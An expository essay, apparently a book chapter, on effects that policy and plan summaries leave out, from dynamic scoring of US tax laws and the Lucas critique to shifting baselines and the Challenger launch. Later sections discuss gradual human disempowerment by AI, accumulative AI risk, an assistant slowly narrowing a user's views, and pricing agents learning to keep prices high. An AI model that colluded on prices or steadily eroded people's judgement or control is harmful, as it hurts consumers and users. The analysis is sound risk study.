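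Testing an agent against copies of itself can mislead because a firm's real rivals are not copies. By Keppo and colleagues' figures, a test with two identical patient agents would predict prices 22 percent above the competitive level, but the actual figure could be 7 percent against a rival with different data or 36 percent with a third seller. A copy test can also miss harm entirely. Bichler and colleagues found that agents working from summarized results compete with their own copies, but a similar agent, paired with one that held its price high, learned to charge slightly less than that price instead of driving prices down. Testing against a range of likely rivals would be better but would take more computing time. Keppo and colleagues tested only a handful of combinations, and their experiments took more than 2,000 hours of computing.

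### A shared register of plans

Alternatively, planners could enter their intentions in a shared register, where a reviewer could see that nineteen other funds intended to sell the same shares. Firms would have good reason to refuse, because a fund that announces a large sale in advance will get a worse price. Companies were similarly reluctant when Canadian analysts asked them about future projects. A register that everyone can read may also just shift the crowding elsewhere, since 4,000 drivers who see that a road is empty may all choose it.

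In pricing, a shared register could cause the harm it was meant to prevent, since agents that can see rivals' prices find it easier to keep their own high. The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust and Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that some scholars instead recommend requiring firms to develop their algorithms independently and not share data. Sharing data also carries a legal risk. Hovenkamp explains in *algorithmic price fixing* that exchanging information is usually not illegal in itself under US law, but courts can treat it as supporting evidence of price fixing. The US government recently reached settlements with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and Agri Stats, which collects data from meat producers. According to Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* (2026), those settlements and new laws in California and New York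 show which features of algorithmic pricing are likely to attract scrutiny.

A regulator could keep the register confidential and tell each reviewer only whether a plan would add to a dangerous concentration. That keeps rivals from seeing each other's prices, but it shows one office in detail what every firm intends to do and lets that office decide whose plan goes ahead. A mistake by the office would affect everyone at once, as a mistake in a shared hiring program does.

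The road example suggests that this much control isn't always worth having. The average trip is shortest, at 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link. To achieve this, the city would have to keep the other 3,500 off a road that would save each of them more than 20 minutes, or charge a toll high enough to deter them. If it closed the link, the average trip would be about 19 seconds longer than this minimum, and no one would have to decide who could use it.

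## Behavioral responses left out of policy estimates

The drivers in the road example changed their routes because the city built a link. A behavioural response is a change like this in what people or firms do because a plan was carried out. Forecasters count some responses to a plan and leave out others, usually without listing them. Budget estimates for the US Congress are unusually explicit about these choices.

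A 10 percent tax on a product with sales of $1 billion a year would raise $100 million a year if buyers bought as much as before, but only about $80 million if sales fell by 20 percent. Neither figure includes what sellers would lose from the $200 million drop in sales, because a budget estimate covers only the government's own accounts.

The official estimates include some behavioral responses, although people often call them "static" and assume they would show the $100 million. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, who prepare them, would report something like the $80 million. The Tax Policy Center's *What Are Dynamic Scoring and Dynamic Analysis* gives the example of a cigarette tax, where the official estimate allows for people smoking less. The estimators also predict how many people will claim a new benefit or make more use of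 a tax deduction.

These conventional estimates are based on the assumption that a bill won't change gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. They also leave out the bill's effects on employment, investment and interest rates. A dynamic estimate includes all of these changes and their effects on the budget.

Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Scoring*, point out that the line between the effects conventional estimates include and those they leave out makes little economic sense. If a woman responds to a benefit cut by giving up her claim and working longer hours, a conventional estimate counts the benefit she no longer receives but not the tax on her extra wages. They also describe a proposal to admit more highly skilled immigrants, for which the excluded effect on the budget was much larger than the included one and had the opposite sign.

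### Feedback in two tax laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large bill of tax and spending cuts. House Speaker Mike Johnson complained that the official estimate didn't give Republicans "any credit for the extraordinary economic growth" they expected from it, according to Reason's *The Big Beautiful Bill Will Require Even More Borrowing Than Previously Thought* (2025). The estimate did exclude growth, but when the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) released a dynamic estimate in June, which included the bill's effects on the economy, the projected cost was higher.

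The table compares that bill with the 2017 tax law and with the version of the 2025 bill that Congress finally enacted.

| Plan and period | Conventional cost | Saved through growth | Added by higher interest rates | Dynamic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 tax law, 2018–2027 | $1,456 billion | $451 billion | $66 billion | $1,071 billion |
| 2025 House bill, 2025–2034 | $2.4 trillion | $85 billion | $441 billion | $2.8 trillion |
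| 2025 act as passed, 2025–2034 | $4.1 trillion | $280 billion | $405 billion | $4.2 trillion |

The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) projected that the law would raise output by an average of 0.7 percent over the decade. The resulting tax revenue, minus the added interest, would reduce the law's cost by about a quarter. For the House bill, CBO expected higher interest rates to cost the government about five times as much as growth would save.

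The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its conventional figure includes about $720 billion of interest on the money the government would borrow to pay for the act. Without that interest, the conventional cost was $3.4 trillion, the figure in Bloomberg's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). The enacted version's other figures are CBO's, as reported in CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*. (CRFB is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, and OBBBA stands for One Big Beautiful Bill Act.)

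Interest matters so much because the government has to keep refinancing its existing debt. CBO expects the act to make the rate on ten-year government bonds 0.14 percentage points higher in 2034. Federal debt is now roughly $32 trillion, slightly more than GDP, so an increase of that size would cost about $45 billion a year once the government had refinanced all its debt. A summary that ranked the law's effects by their apparent size would probably leave out the change in interest rates, because 0.14 points looks small.

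### When the estimates arrive

Dynamic estimates are rare and often come too late to affect a vote. The Joint Committee's analysis of the final version of the 2017 law is dated two days after Congress passed it, although the staff had already analysed an earlier version. CBO released its dynamic estimate of the 2025 House bill almost four weeks after the House passed it, but before the final vote in July. Its dynamic estimate of the enacted law appeared in February 2026.

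The House has changed its mind several times about whether it wants them. Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* (2025) explains that a 2003 rule required an analysis of how tax bills would affect the economy, and that in 2015 the House began asking for a single figure for the feedback. It suspended that requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2023. The rule covers bills whose budgetary effects exceed a quarter of one percent of GDP in any year, as well as others that committee chairs designate as major. When Elmendorf and colleagues examined about 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024, only one bill was large enough to qualify by size, and its excluded effects turned out to be negligible. (They left out some of the largest bills because these were hard to code.)

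CBO has explained its dynamic analysis in much more detail this year. Its regular budget outlook (CBO 2026) includes the 2025 act's economic effects and puts the act's cost at $4.7 trillion for 2026 to 2035. CBO also published a technical account of its methods. *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (Bart, Falk and Mok 2026) separately covers how much people would work. The agency's April transparency plan (CBO 2026) is meant to help readers judge how estimates would change under different policies or circumstances. But the ordinary cost estimate for a bill is still conventional.

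### Why forecasters disagree

CBO (2026) estimates that, in the long run, each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises the ten-year interest rate by almost 0.02 percentage points. A one-percentage-point rise in that rate cuts private investment by 4.6 percent a year, so the extra point of debt cuts it by almost 0.1 percent. Lower investment reduces what the economy can produce, which changes the debt ratio and interest rates again. CBO repeats the calculation until the results barely change.

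Forecasters have to estimate a number for every step, and they choose different numbers or leave out different steps. CRFB collected these estimates of how feedback from the 2025 act would change deficits through 2034.

| Forecaster | Effect of feedback on deficits |
|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | $2.1 trillion lower |
| Tax Foundation | $1 trillion lower |
| Tax Policy Center | $100 billion higher |
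| CBO | $125 billion higher |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | $420 billion higher, excluding interest |
| Budget Lab at Yale | $1.6 trillion higher |

The Tax Foundation's figure leaves out the damage that extra debt does through interest rates and slower growth, which is the largest cost in CBO's calculation. CRFB calls the White House figure "far outside of the mainstream", and the other forecasters' figures also vary widely. CBO's result is close to changing sign, because the $125 billion feedback cost is the difference between two much larger numbers and would fall to zero if growth saved 45 percent more than CBO expects.

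Later economic data won't settle the argument, because nobody can observe the same decade without the act. New tariffs and changes in immigration policy have affected the economy at the same time as the act, and CBO warns that this is one reason actual results will differ from its estimates.

### The Lucas critique

Forecasters usually use past behaviour to predict how people will respond to a policy. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that this can fail because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. His argument became known as the Lucas critique, and his examples included the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If people come to expect higher inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and the higher inflation no longer lowers unemployment.

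CBO's figures for household spending illustrate his point. In its model, people who can borrow and save spend 2 cents in a year for each dollar added to their lifetime income. If such a household receives a single $1,000 rebate, it spends about $20 of it that year. If the government instead promises $1,000 every year for 40 years, the promise is worth about $23,100 today at 3 percent interest, and the household spends about $460 in the first year. An analyst who studied only one-off rebates would conclude that such people spend 2 percent of a tax cut, and would underestimate the effect of a permanent one by a factor of 23.

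The same problem affected estimates of the 2017 law, which cut most individual tax rates only until the end of 2025. The Joint Committee's staff combined three models. In the first, weighted 0.4, people expect current conditions to last forever. In the second, also weighted 0.4, they foresee every change and work more in the years when taxes are low. In the third, weighted 0.2, their foresight is more limited. Congress made most of the expiring cuts permanent in 2025, so a taxpayer who had planned around the law as written would have been wrong.

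Lucas wanted forecasters to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as how much people value leisure. The two models in which people have foresight come closer to this, but they can't produce an answer if people foresee debt growing faster than the economy forever. So the staff had to assume that the government would eventually stabilize its debt, although nothing in the law required this.

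Economists cite the Lucas critique more often than they show that it matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in 1995 and found almost no evidence that it had mattered in the cases researchers had tested. It is still a good reason for caution when a plan would create conditions well outside people's past experience. For example, CBO measures changes in interest rates relative to their level in 1995 to 2004, when federal debt was less than half of GDP. Lenders might react more strongly to new borrowing now that the debt exceeds GDP.

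### Safer cars and more efficient ones

Behavioural responses can also reduce the benefits of a safety or energy rule. The share of the expected gain that people lose in this way is

share lost = 1 − (actual gain / expected gain).

A share of 0 means the plan works as the engineers predicted, a share of 1 means it achieves nothing, and a share above 1 means it makes matters worse.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules made drivers feel safer and take more risks, which cancelled virtually the whole benefit of the rules. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required seat belts, padded dashboards and other devices. Some of Peltzman's data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

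Later research doesn't support so large an effect for seat belts. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states over time and found that seat belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had claimed. The best estimate is therefore that riskier driving offsets almost none of the benefit of seat belts, though a small offset would be hard to detect.

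A federal study in 2009 found that antilock brakes reduced non-fatal crashes by 6 percent for cars but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. In an earlier trial with Munich taxis, observers saw drivers with antilock brakes take more risks, and these drivers had about as many accidents as those without them. A plausible explanation is that drivers notice better brakes whenever they use them, whereas they seldom think about a padded dashboard. But the federal study can't show how much of the missing benefit was due to behaviour, so there is no reliable single figure for the Peltzman effect.

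In energy policy, the equivalent is the rebound effect. Suppose a woman who drives 12,000 miles a year replaces a car that gets 30 miles to the gallon with one that gets 40. If she drove as much as before, she would use 300 gallons a year instead of 400. But because each mile is now cheaper, she drives another 400 miles, which takes 10 gallons. She saves 90 gallons, 10 percent less than expected.

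Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues concluded in 2013 that direct responses like hers typically cancel 5 to 30 percent of the expected energy savings, and that the total loss, including effects on the wider economy, was no more than 60 percent. Paul Brockway and colleagues were less optimistic in a 2021 review, finding that the loss across the whole economy may exceed half. These economy-wide figures include, for example, the energy needed to make whatever people buy with the money they save on fuel. They are less certain, because researchers mostly get them from models of the economy rather than by observing drivers.

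The woman presumably values the extra 400 miles from the rebound. A complete summary would count that benefit to her, along with the added pollution, congestion and crash risk for everyone else.

### Whether to include feedback

Officials can exploit disagreement about how people will respond. US regulators assumed a rebound of 10 percent when they tightened fuel-economy standards under President Obama in 2012. By their definition, this meant that driving would rise 0.1 percent for each 1 percent fall in the fuel cost of a mile. They raised the figure to 20 percent when they weakened the standards under President Trump in 2020, then returned to 10 percent under President Biden. Assuming a higher rebound increases the predicted amount of driving and number of crashes, which makes a strict standard look worse. Some research supported each choice, but each also favoured the administration's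 policy.

Dynamic budget estimates offer more opportunities of this kind because they depend on more assumptions. They also take much longer to produce. CBO publishes about 700 cost estimates in a typical year, and the two agencies privately send Congress thousands more, often for bills that change within days. Conventional estimates at least leave out the same kinds of effect for every bill, so legislators can compare bills.

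The usual reply is that leaving feedback out has the same effect on the total as assuming it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a major tax law. The responses that conventional estimates include aren't always easier to predict than feedback. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it optional for states to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CBO then had to estimate how many states would do so. It assigned probabilities to several outcomes and included the result (CBO, 2025).

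Still, zero can be the best available guess. Including an unbiased estimate of the feedback brings the total closer to the truth, on average, only when the estimate's typical error is smaller than the feedback itself. Including the feedback would almost certainly help for highly skilled immigrants, where the excluded effect is large and well researched. For some proposed cuts to food assistance, CBO couldn't tell without detailed analysis whether people would work more or less. Elmendorf and colleagues also judge the research on faster infrastructure permits too thin to support a credible dynamic estimate.

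Elmendorf (2015), a former CBO director, similarly recommended in *Dynamic Scoring* that official estimates include feedback for major proposals but not minor ones. This seems right, as long as the summary of a minor proposal states that nobody estimated the feedback.

### Showing a range

CBO gives Congress a single figure for each bill, near the middle of the outcomes it considers most likely. Its technical work already includes some of the inputs for a range. For example, its central estimate is that an extra dollar of demand raises output by a total of $1.15 over the first year, with low and high estimates of $0.38 and $1.90. Combining all the low assumptions in one calculation and all the high ones in another would make the range too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. A forecaster can instead run the model many times with different combinations of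 assumptions and report the middle 80 percent of the results.

A summary of a large plan should also report how much the estimates differ between forecasters who use different models. For the 2025 act, it could read: "The conventional cost is $4.1 trillion. Growth would save about $280 billion and higher interest rates would add about $405 billion. Other forecasters' estimates of the net effect range from a saving of $2.1 trillion to a further cost of $1.6 trillion. The act increases deficits in all of them." Listing growth and interest separately shows the reviewer that CBO's small net figure combines two large, uncertain effects. The summary should also name the assumption that most affects the estimates, which here is how much extra debt raises interest rates and slows growth.

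A smaller plan needs only one sentence. For the sales tax, the summary could give the probable revenue as $80 million, with $90 million if sales fell by 10 percent and $70 million if they fell by 30 percent. If the government needs $75 million for a new clinic, the reviewer can see that the tax might not raise enough.

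## Shifting baselines and slow institutional change

Companies took water from a river one after another, and each measured its effect from a level that earlier projects had already lowered. Any baseline (the state of affairs without the plan) can hide a long decline if it moves with every approval.

Suppose a county has 1,000 hectares of woodland and approves one development a year for twenty years. Each development clears 3 percent of the woodland that remains, so the share left after *n* approvals is 0.97ⁿ, or 54 percent after twenty.

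| Approval | Loss given in the summary | Area cleared | Woodland left | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 30 hectares | 970 hectares | 3% |
| Fifth | 3% | 27 hectares | 859 hectares | 14% |
| Tenth | 3% | 23 hectares | 737 hectares | 26% |
| Twentieth | 3% | 17 hectares | 544 hectares | 46% |

Every summary is accurate, and a reviewer who looked at hectares instead of percentages would think the twentieth development had the smallest effect. The county's old maps would show the total loss, but only if someone thought to consult them. If the county appointed a new reviewer every five years, and each compared the woodland with how it looked on their first day, four reviewers in a row would each see a loss of 14 percent, and none would see the total loss of 46 percent.

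### What fishers remember

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his own profession in a one-page 1995 article, "Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries". He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes more seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

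Pauly did not test his argument, but later surveys of fishers mostly support it. Among 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, the old ones named five times as many depleted species as the young ones. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones had. A longer career gives more chances of a record catch, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a study of a Brazilian fishing town, 73 percent of the older beach-net fishermen recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

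Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages. In 55 of the 64 results with a clear direction, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered better conditions or had noticed more change. The pattern was stronger for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) than for climate (24 of 31).

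These results are less conclusive than they sound. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each one regardless of its size or statistical significance. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, and researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published. No study followed the same people over time. About 80 percent of the results came from farmers, fishers and others in similar work, so they are weak evidence about the officials who approve plans.

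Officials sometimes use a recent baseline, whether or not they have forgotten an older one. In 2012, a UK government conservation body used data from the previous ten years to set restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, this ignored two centuries of loss. A survey question can also use too recent a baseline. In *Public perception of an important urban estuary*, respondents thought Miami's Biscayne Bay had declined only slightly in the last decade, although government researchers described it as "at a tipping point". But some of the worst losses probably happened more than twenty years ago, so the respondents may have been right about the decade.

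The choice of baseline also matters when conditions improve. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a district of Harbin, in northeastern China, where the river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is 88 percent higher than in 2000 but 19 percent lower than in the 1970s, so an honest summary could present the river as a success or as a loss. The researchers also surveyed 1,018 residents and found that direct contact with nature mostly didn't help people understand what had changed, though a deeper interest in nature did. A reviewer who lives beside a river may therefore be no better at noticing its slow decline than one who lives elsewhere.

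### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

People's sense of what is normal can change well within a single career. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather with how far that week's temperature was from its 1981–1990 average. People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold or when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But after a few years of similar temperatures, they stopped remarking on them. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years before.

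People didn't seem to mind the weather any less, since their posts on other subjects remained more negative in such weeks, even after five to ten years. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and the results for heat were less precise than those for cold. Still, the findings suggest that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a slow change is harmless.

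The effect of such a short memory is easy to calculate. If conditions change by *g* each year and people compare them with conditions *L* years ago, then

perceived change = *g* × *L*

however long the change has been going on. With *L* = 5, warming of 0.05°C a year would always seem like 0.25°C, even after 80 years, when the total was 4°C. Moore and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation for a future with high emissions. Measured from 1981 to 2010, US warming by the end of the century was very large. Measured from the moving baseline it was only slightly above zero, and about a quarter of years were cooler than people would have expected.

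Presenting gradual change as a series of yes-or-no facts may make it easier to notice. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about an imaginary town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of its average winter temperature over 80 years, and others saw a graph of whether its lake froze each year. The two sets of graphs had equally strong trends. On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake data still had more effect when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, and when they used real records.

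In a further experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake data thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperature data, although neither record contained one. The journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), recommends the method for improving communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy". The data are accurate, but some of their effect comes from the false impression of a sudden shift. A summary could correct this in a few words: "The lake froze in 38 of the 40 winters before 1980 and in 22 of the 40 since. The change was gradual."

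### The Challenger decision

Organisations can also lose track of their own standards. The best-known account is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

Under the original design, gas wasn't supposed to damage the rings. When engineers found a damaged ring after a flight in 1981, they investigated, decided that the ring had enough margin and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with more damage, and in 1985 gas burned through one ring and damaged the second. Each time, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted and widened the limits. Vaughan, a sociologist, used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which people repeatedly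 depart from a standard without a disaster and come to treat the exceptions as the new standard.

In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Doubts also weakened as they passed up the hierarchy, because senior reviewers received condensed versions of the engineers' work.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, had already criticized the reasoning. When damage reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, officials called this a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no damage. The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were also weak evidence of safety, because such a record is statistically compatible with a risk as high as 12 percent per flight.

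Critics think Vaughan put too much weight on culture. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the launch was an exercise of power. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the joint could kill people, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal.

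These explanations are compatible. Power explains why the engineers lost the argument, but they were also at a disadvantage from the start, on Vaughan's account, because after years of accepted damage they had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. But Challenger is one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Many organisations relax a rule because experience shows that it was too strict, and these cases are rarely studied. The later loss of the shuttle Columbia makes Vaughan's account more convincing, because investigators found in 2003 that NASA had come to accept repeated strikes by insulating foam in much the same way.

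### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI researchers worry that society as a whole could drift like this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees this.
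2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where an economy or state already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more.
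6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

A plan summary is unlikely to mention the plan's small contribution to a slow institutional change. A firm that replaces its accountants with software would report the savings and the redundancies, but not that the government now collects slightly less tax from wages and slightly more from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, but a single firm contributes almost nothing to that shift in funding.

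National statistics might not reveal that people are losing control of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. GDP could grow rapidly throughout, so a government that watched only GDP would think things were going well. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

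One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply "not necessarily", because people would need the state to protect their economic power while economic power was reshaping the state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too mechanical because such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and show society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects open conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people react to what they believe is coming, as depositors do in a bank run.

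Jedlička is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. But "not necessarily" supports only the claim that resistance might fail, not that it probably would.

Another objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners can tell them to protect human influence. The reply is that a firm that did so would lose business to rivals that didn't. This is plausible without regulation, but a rule that bound every firm would remove much of the competitive pressure.

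Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation, but this may not continue with AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may outperform people at nearly all mental work. So the argument depends heavily on whether there will still be enough work that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

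### Harm without an incident

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which an extremely powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, false information and lost jobs gradually weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

A society can survive shocks up to some limit. Each smaller harm lowers that limit slightly, with no visible result until a shock exceeds it. People would then probably blame the shock, even if the society had survived a similar one twenty years earlier. Nobody knows how to measure this limit. Ecologists could estimate how much mining a West Virginian stream would tolerate because they had 223 streams to compare. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to other work, so a reviewer can use her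 hypothesis to identify what to worry about, but not to decide when to refuse a plan.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the idea of accumulating risk to everyday use. They call the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use "trajectory neglect", and attribute it to safety assessments' focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer might be sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the assistant might make it harder for that person to consider other explanations.

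Li and colleagues trace the neglect to problems of salience, attribution and measurement. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. When a person grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or the person may be using it because they are lonely. Measurement requires researchers to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average may hide a group that suffers harm.

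Attribution corresponds to *a* in the scoring rule that left out the delivery delays. That example assumed the planner already knew the size of every effect, so measuring effects is an additional problem.

Li and colleagues wrote a position paper, which offers no proof of harm. They say that repeated use may also help people, and mention evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness for a short time. They also discuss a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on participants' outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't establish that the extra use caused them.

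Long studies are also expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues would therefore require more evidence for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. They would also let companies test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence accumulates.

### AI's share of Google's new code

Small approvals can add up to a large change, even one that nobody has shown to be harmful. In October 2024, Google said that AI was writing about 25 percent of its new code. The share was 50 percent in the fall of 2025 and, according to the company, 75 percent by April 2026. A company can get this far without anyone proposing that AI should write most of its code, because each team only has to approve a better tool or use an existing one more.

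The figures don't show that Google's engineers write less code than before. If they still write the same amount, AI now writes nine times as much as in 2024, and the total has tripled. The change may well be an improvement. But if Google's directors had needed to approve a move to 75 percent in one step in 2024, they would probably have asked who would check the extra code and whether engineers could maintain it if the AI tools failed. Nobody has to answer those questions when the change comes in small steps.

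### Fixed baselines

A fixed baseline is a reference point that stays the same however many plans reviewers approve. In the woodland example, each summary would need one extra sentence. After the eighth approval, it would read, "This leaves 784 hectares of the original 1,000." A county that had promised to keep 80 percent of its woodland would have to stop approving plans after the seventh or openly break its promise.

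Somebody has to choose the baseline date, and the Harbin figures show how much that choice matters. Some ecosystems have also changed too much to return to their original state. Soga and Gaston say that information about the past may then be almost the only way to correct people's baselines, but that its effects are often weak and short-lived. Those limits are a reason to print the historical figure in every summary instead of relying on an occasional public campaign.

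Some baselines should move. An engineer designing a storm drain needs recent rainfall figures, because a drain sized for 1950 rainfall may now be too small. Old standards can also be wrong. A hospital that still judged itself by 1950 practice would have to count as an exception every patient who went home the day after an operation.

It is therefore better to use both kinds of baseline. Recent conditions are the right starting point for predicting a plan's effects, and a fixed point shows the total change. Reviewers should be able to change the fixed point, but only in a separate decision that states the old and new standards. Requiring a reason would not be enough, since NASA's engineers had a reason each time they accepted more damage. They also needed to compare the damage with the original requirement, which allowed none.

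### Approvals that expire

With scheduled re-approval, a permission lapses on a set date unless the reviewer renews it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $1,000 without asking, and a manager raises the limit by 10 percent every month. After two years the limit is about $9,850. If the permission expired then, the manager would have to decide whether to renew it, and could ask whether raising the limit from $1,000 to $9,850 in one step would have seemed reasonable. Similarly, the Columbia investigators recommended that NASA recertify the whole shuttle, down to its materials, before flying it beyond 2010.

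Renewal can become a habit. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. A reviewer who has to renew hundreds of permissions may stop reading them, as people do when an agent asks for approval too often. Expiry dates therefore make sense mainly for permissions that have grown a great deal or would be hard to withdraw later.

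Refusing to renew is also a real option only if the organisation can still go back. A firm that dismissed all its accountants five years ago can't easily switch off the software that replaced them. To keep that option, it would have to hold the review while some of them still worked there, or keep a few on to close the books by hand once a year.

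## What simplified descriptions leave out of large planned schemes

The dismissed accountants probably knew things that the ledgers didn't record, such as which customers pay late but always pay. A planner who knew the firm only through its ledgers wouldn't take the loss of that knowledge into account. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that some of the worst planning failures of the twentieth century began with similar omissions.

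Scott wrote about legibility, his term for making a society or landscape simple enough to be recorded and managed from a centre. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an online debate on the book, summarizes his starting point: states can exert power only over what they can know about, and knowing requires measuring and simplifying. He thought this could go wrong in four steps:

1. A planner records the few features that are easy to count and useful for the purpose at hand.
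2. The planner acts as if the record were complete.
3. The planner reshapes the world to fit the record, because a simpler world is easier to count and control.
4. The reshaping damages processes that nobody recorded, including some on which the counted output depended.

The third step makes this worse than an ordinary omission. In Scott's cases, planners remove things because the record doesn't include them, whereas leaving the delays out of the delivery firm's summary didn't make them longer.

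### Scientific forestry in Germany

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so they needed to know how much timber they had. In one method Scott describes, assistants walked through the forest in a line, carrying nails in several colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so counting those left over gave the number of trees of each size. Foresters then used tables to convert the counts into volumes of wood and to predict future growth. The tables didn't cover the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers took from the forest, or the insects and fungi in it.

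Foresters next made the forest more like the tables. They cleared mixed woodland, planted rows of same-aged Norway spruce or Scots pine, and removed the underbrush. The first plantings grew very well. The economist DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, says forest owners prospered for "the first century or so". A spruce stand takes roughly a century to mature, so the people who planted the first crop didn't live to see how the second grew.

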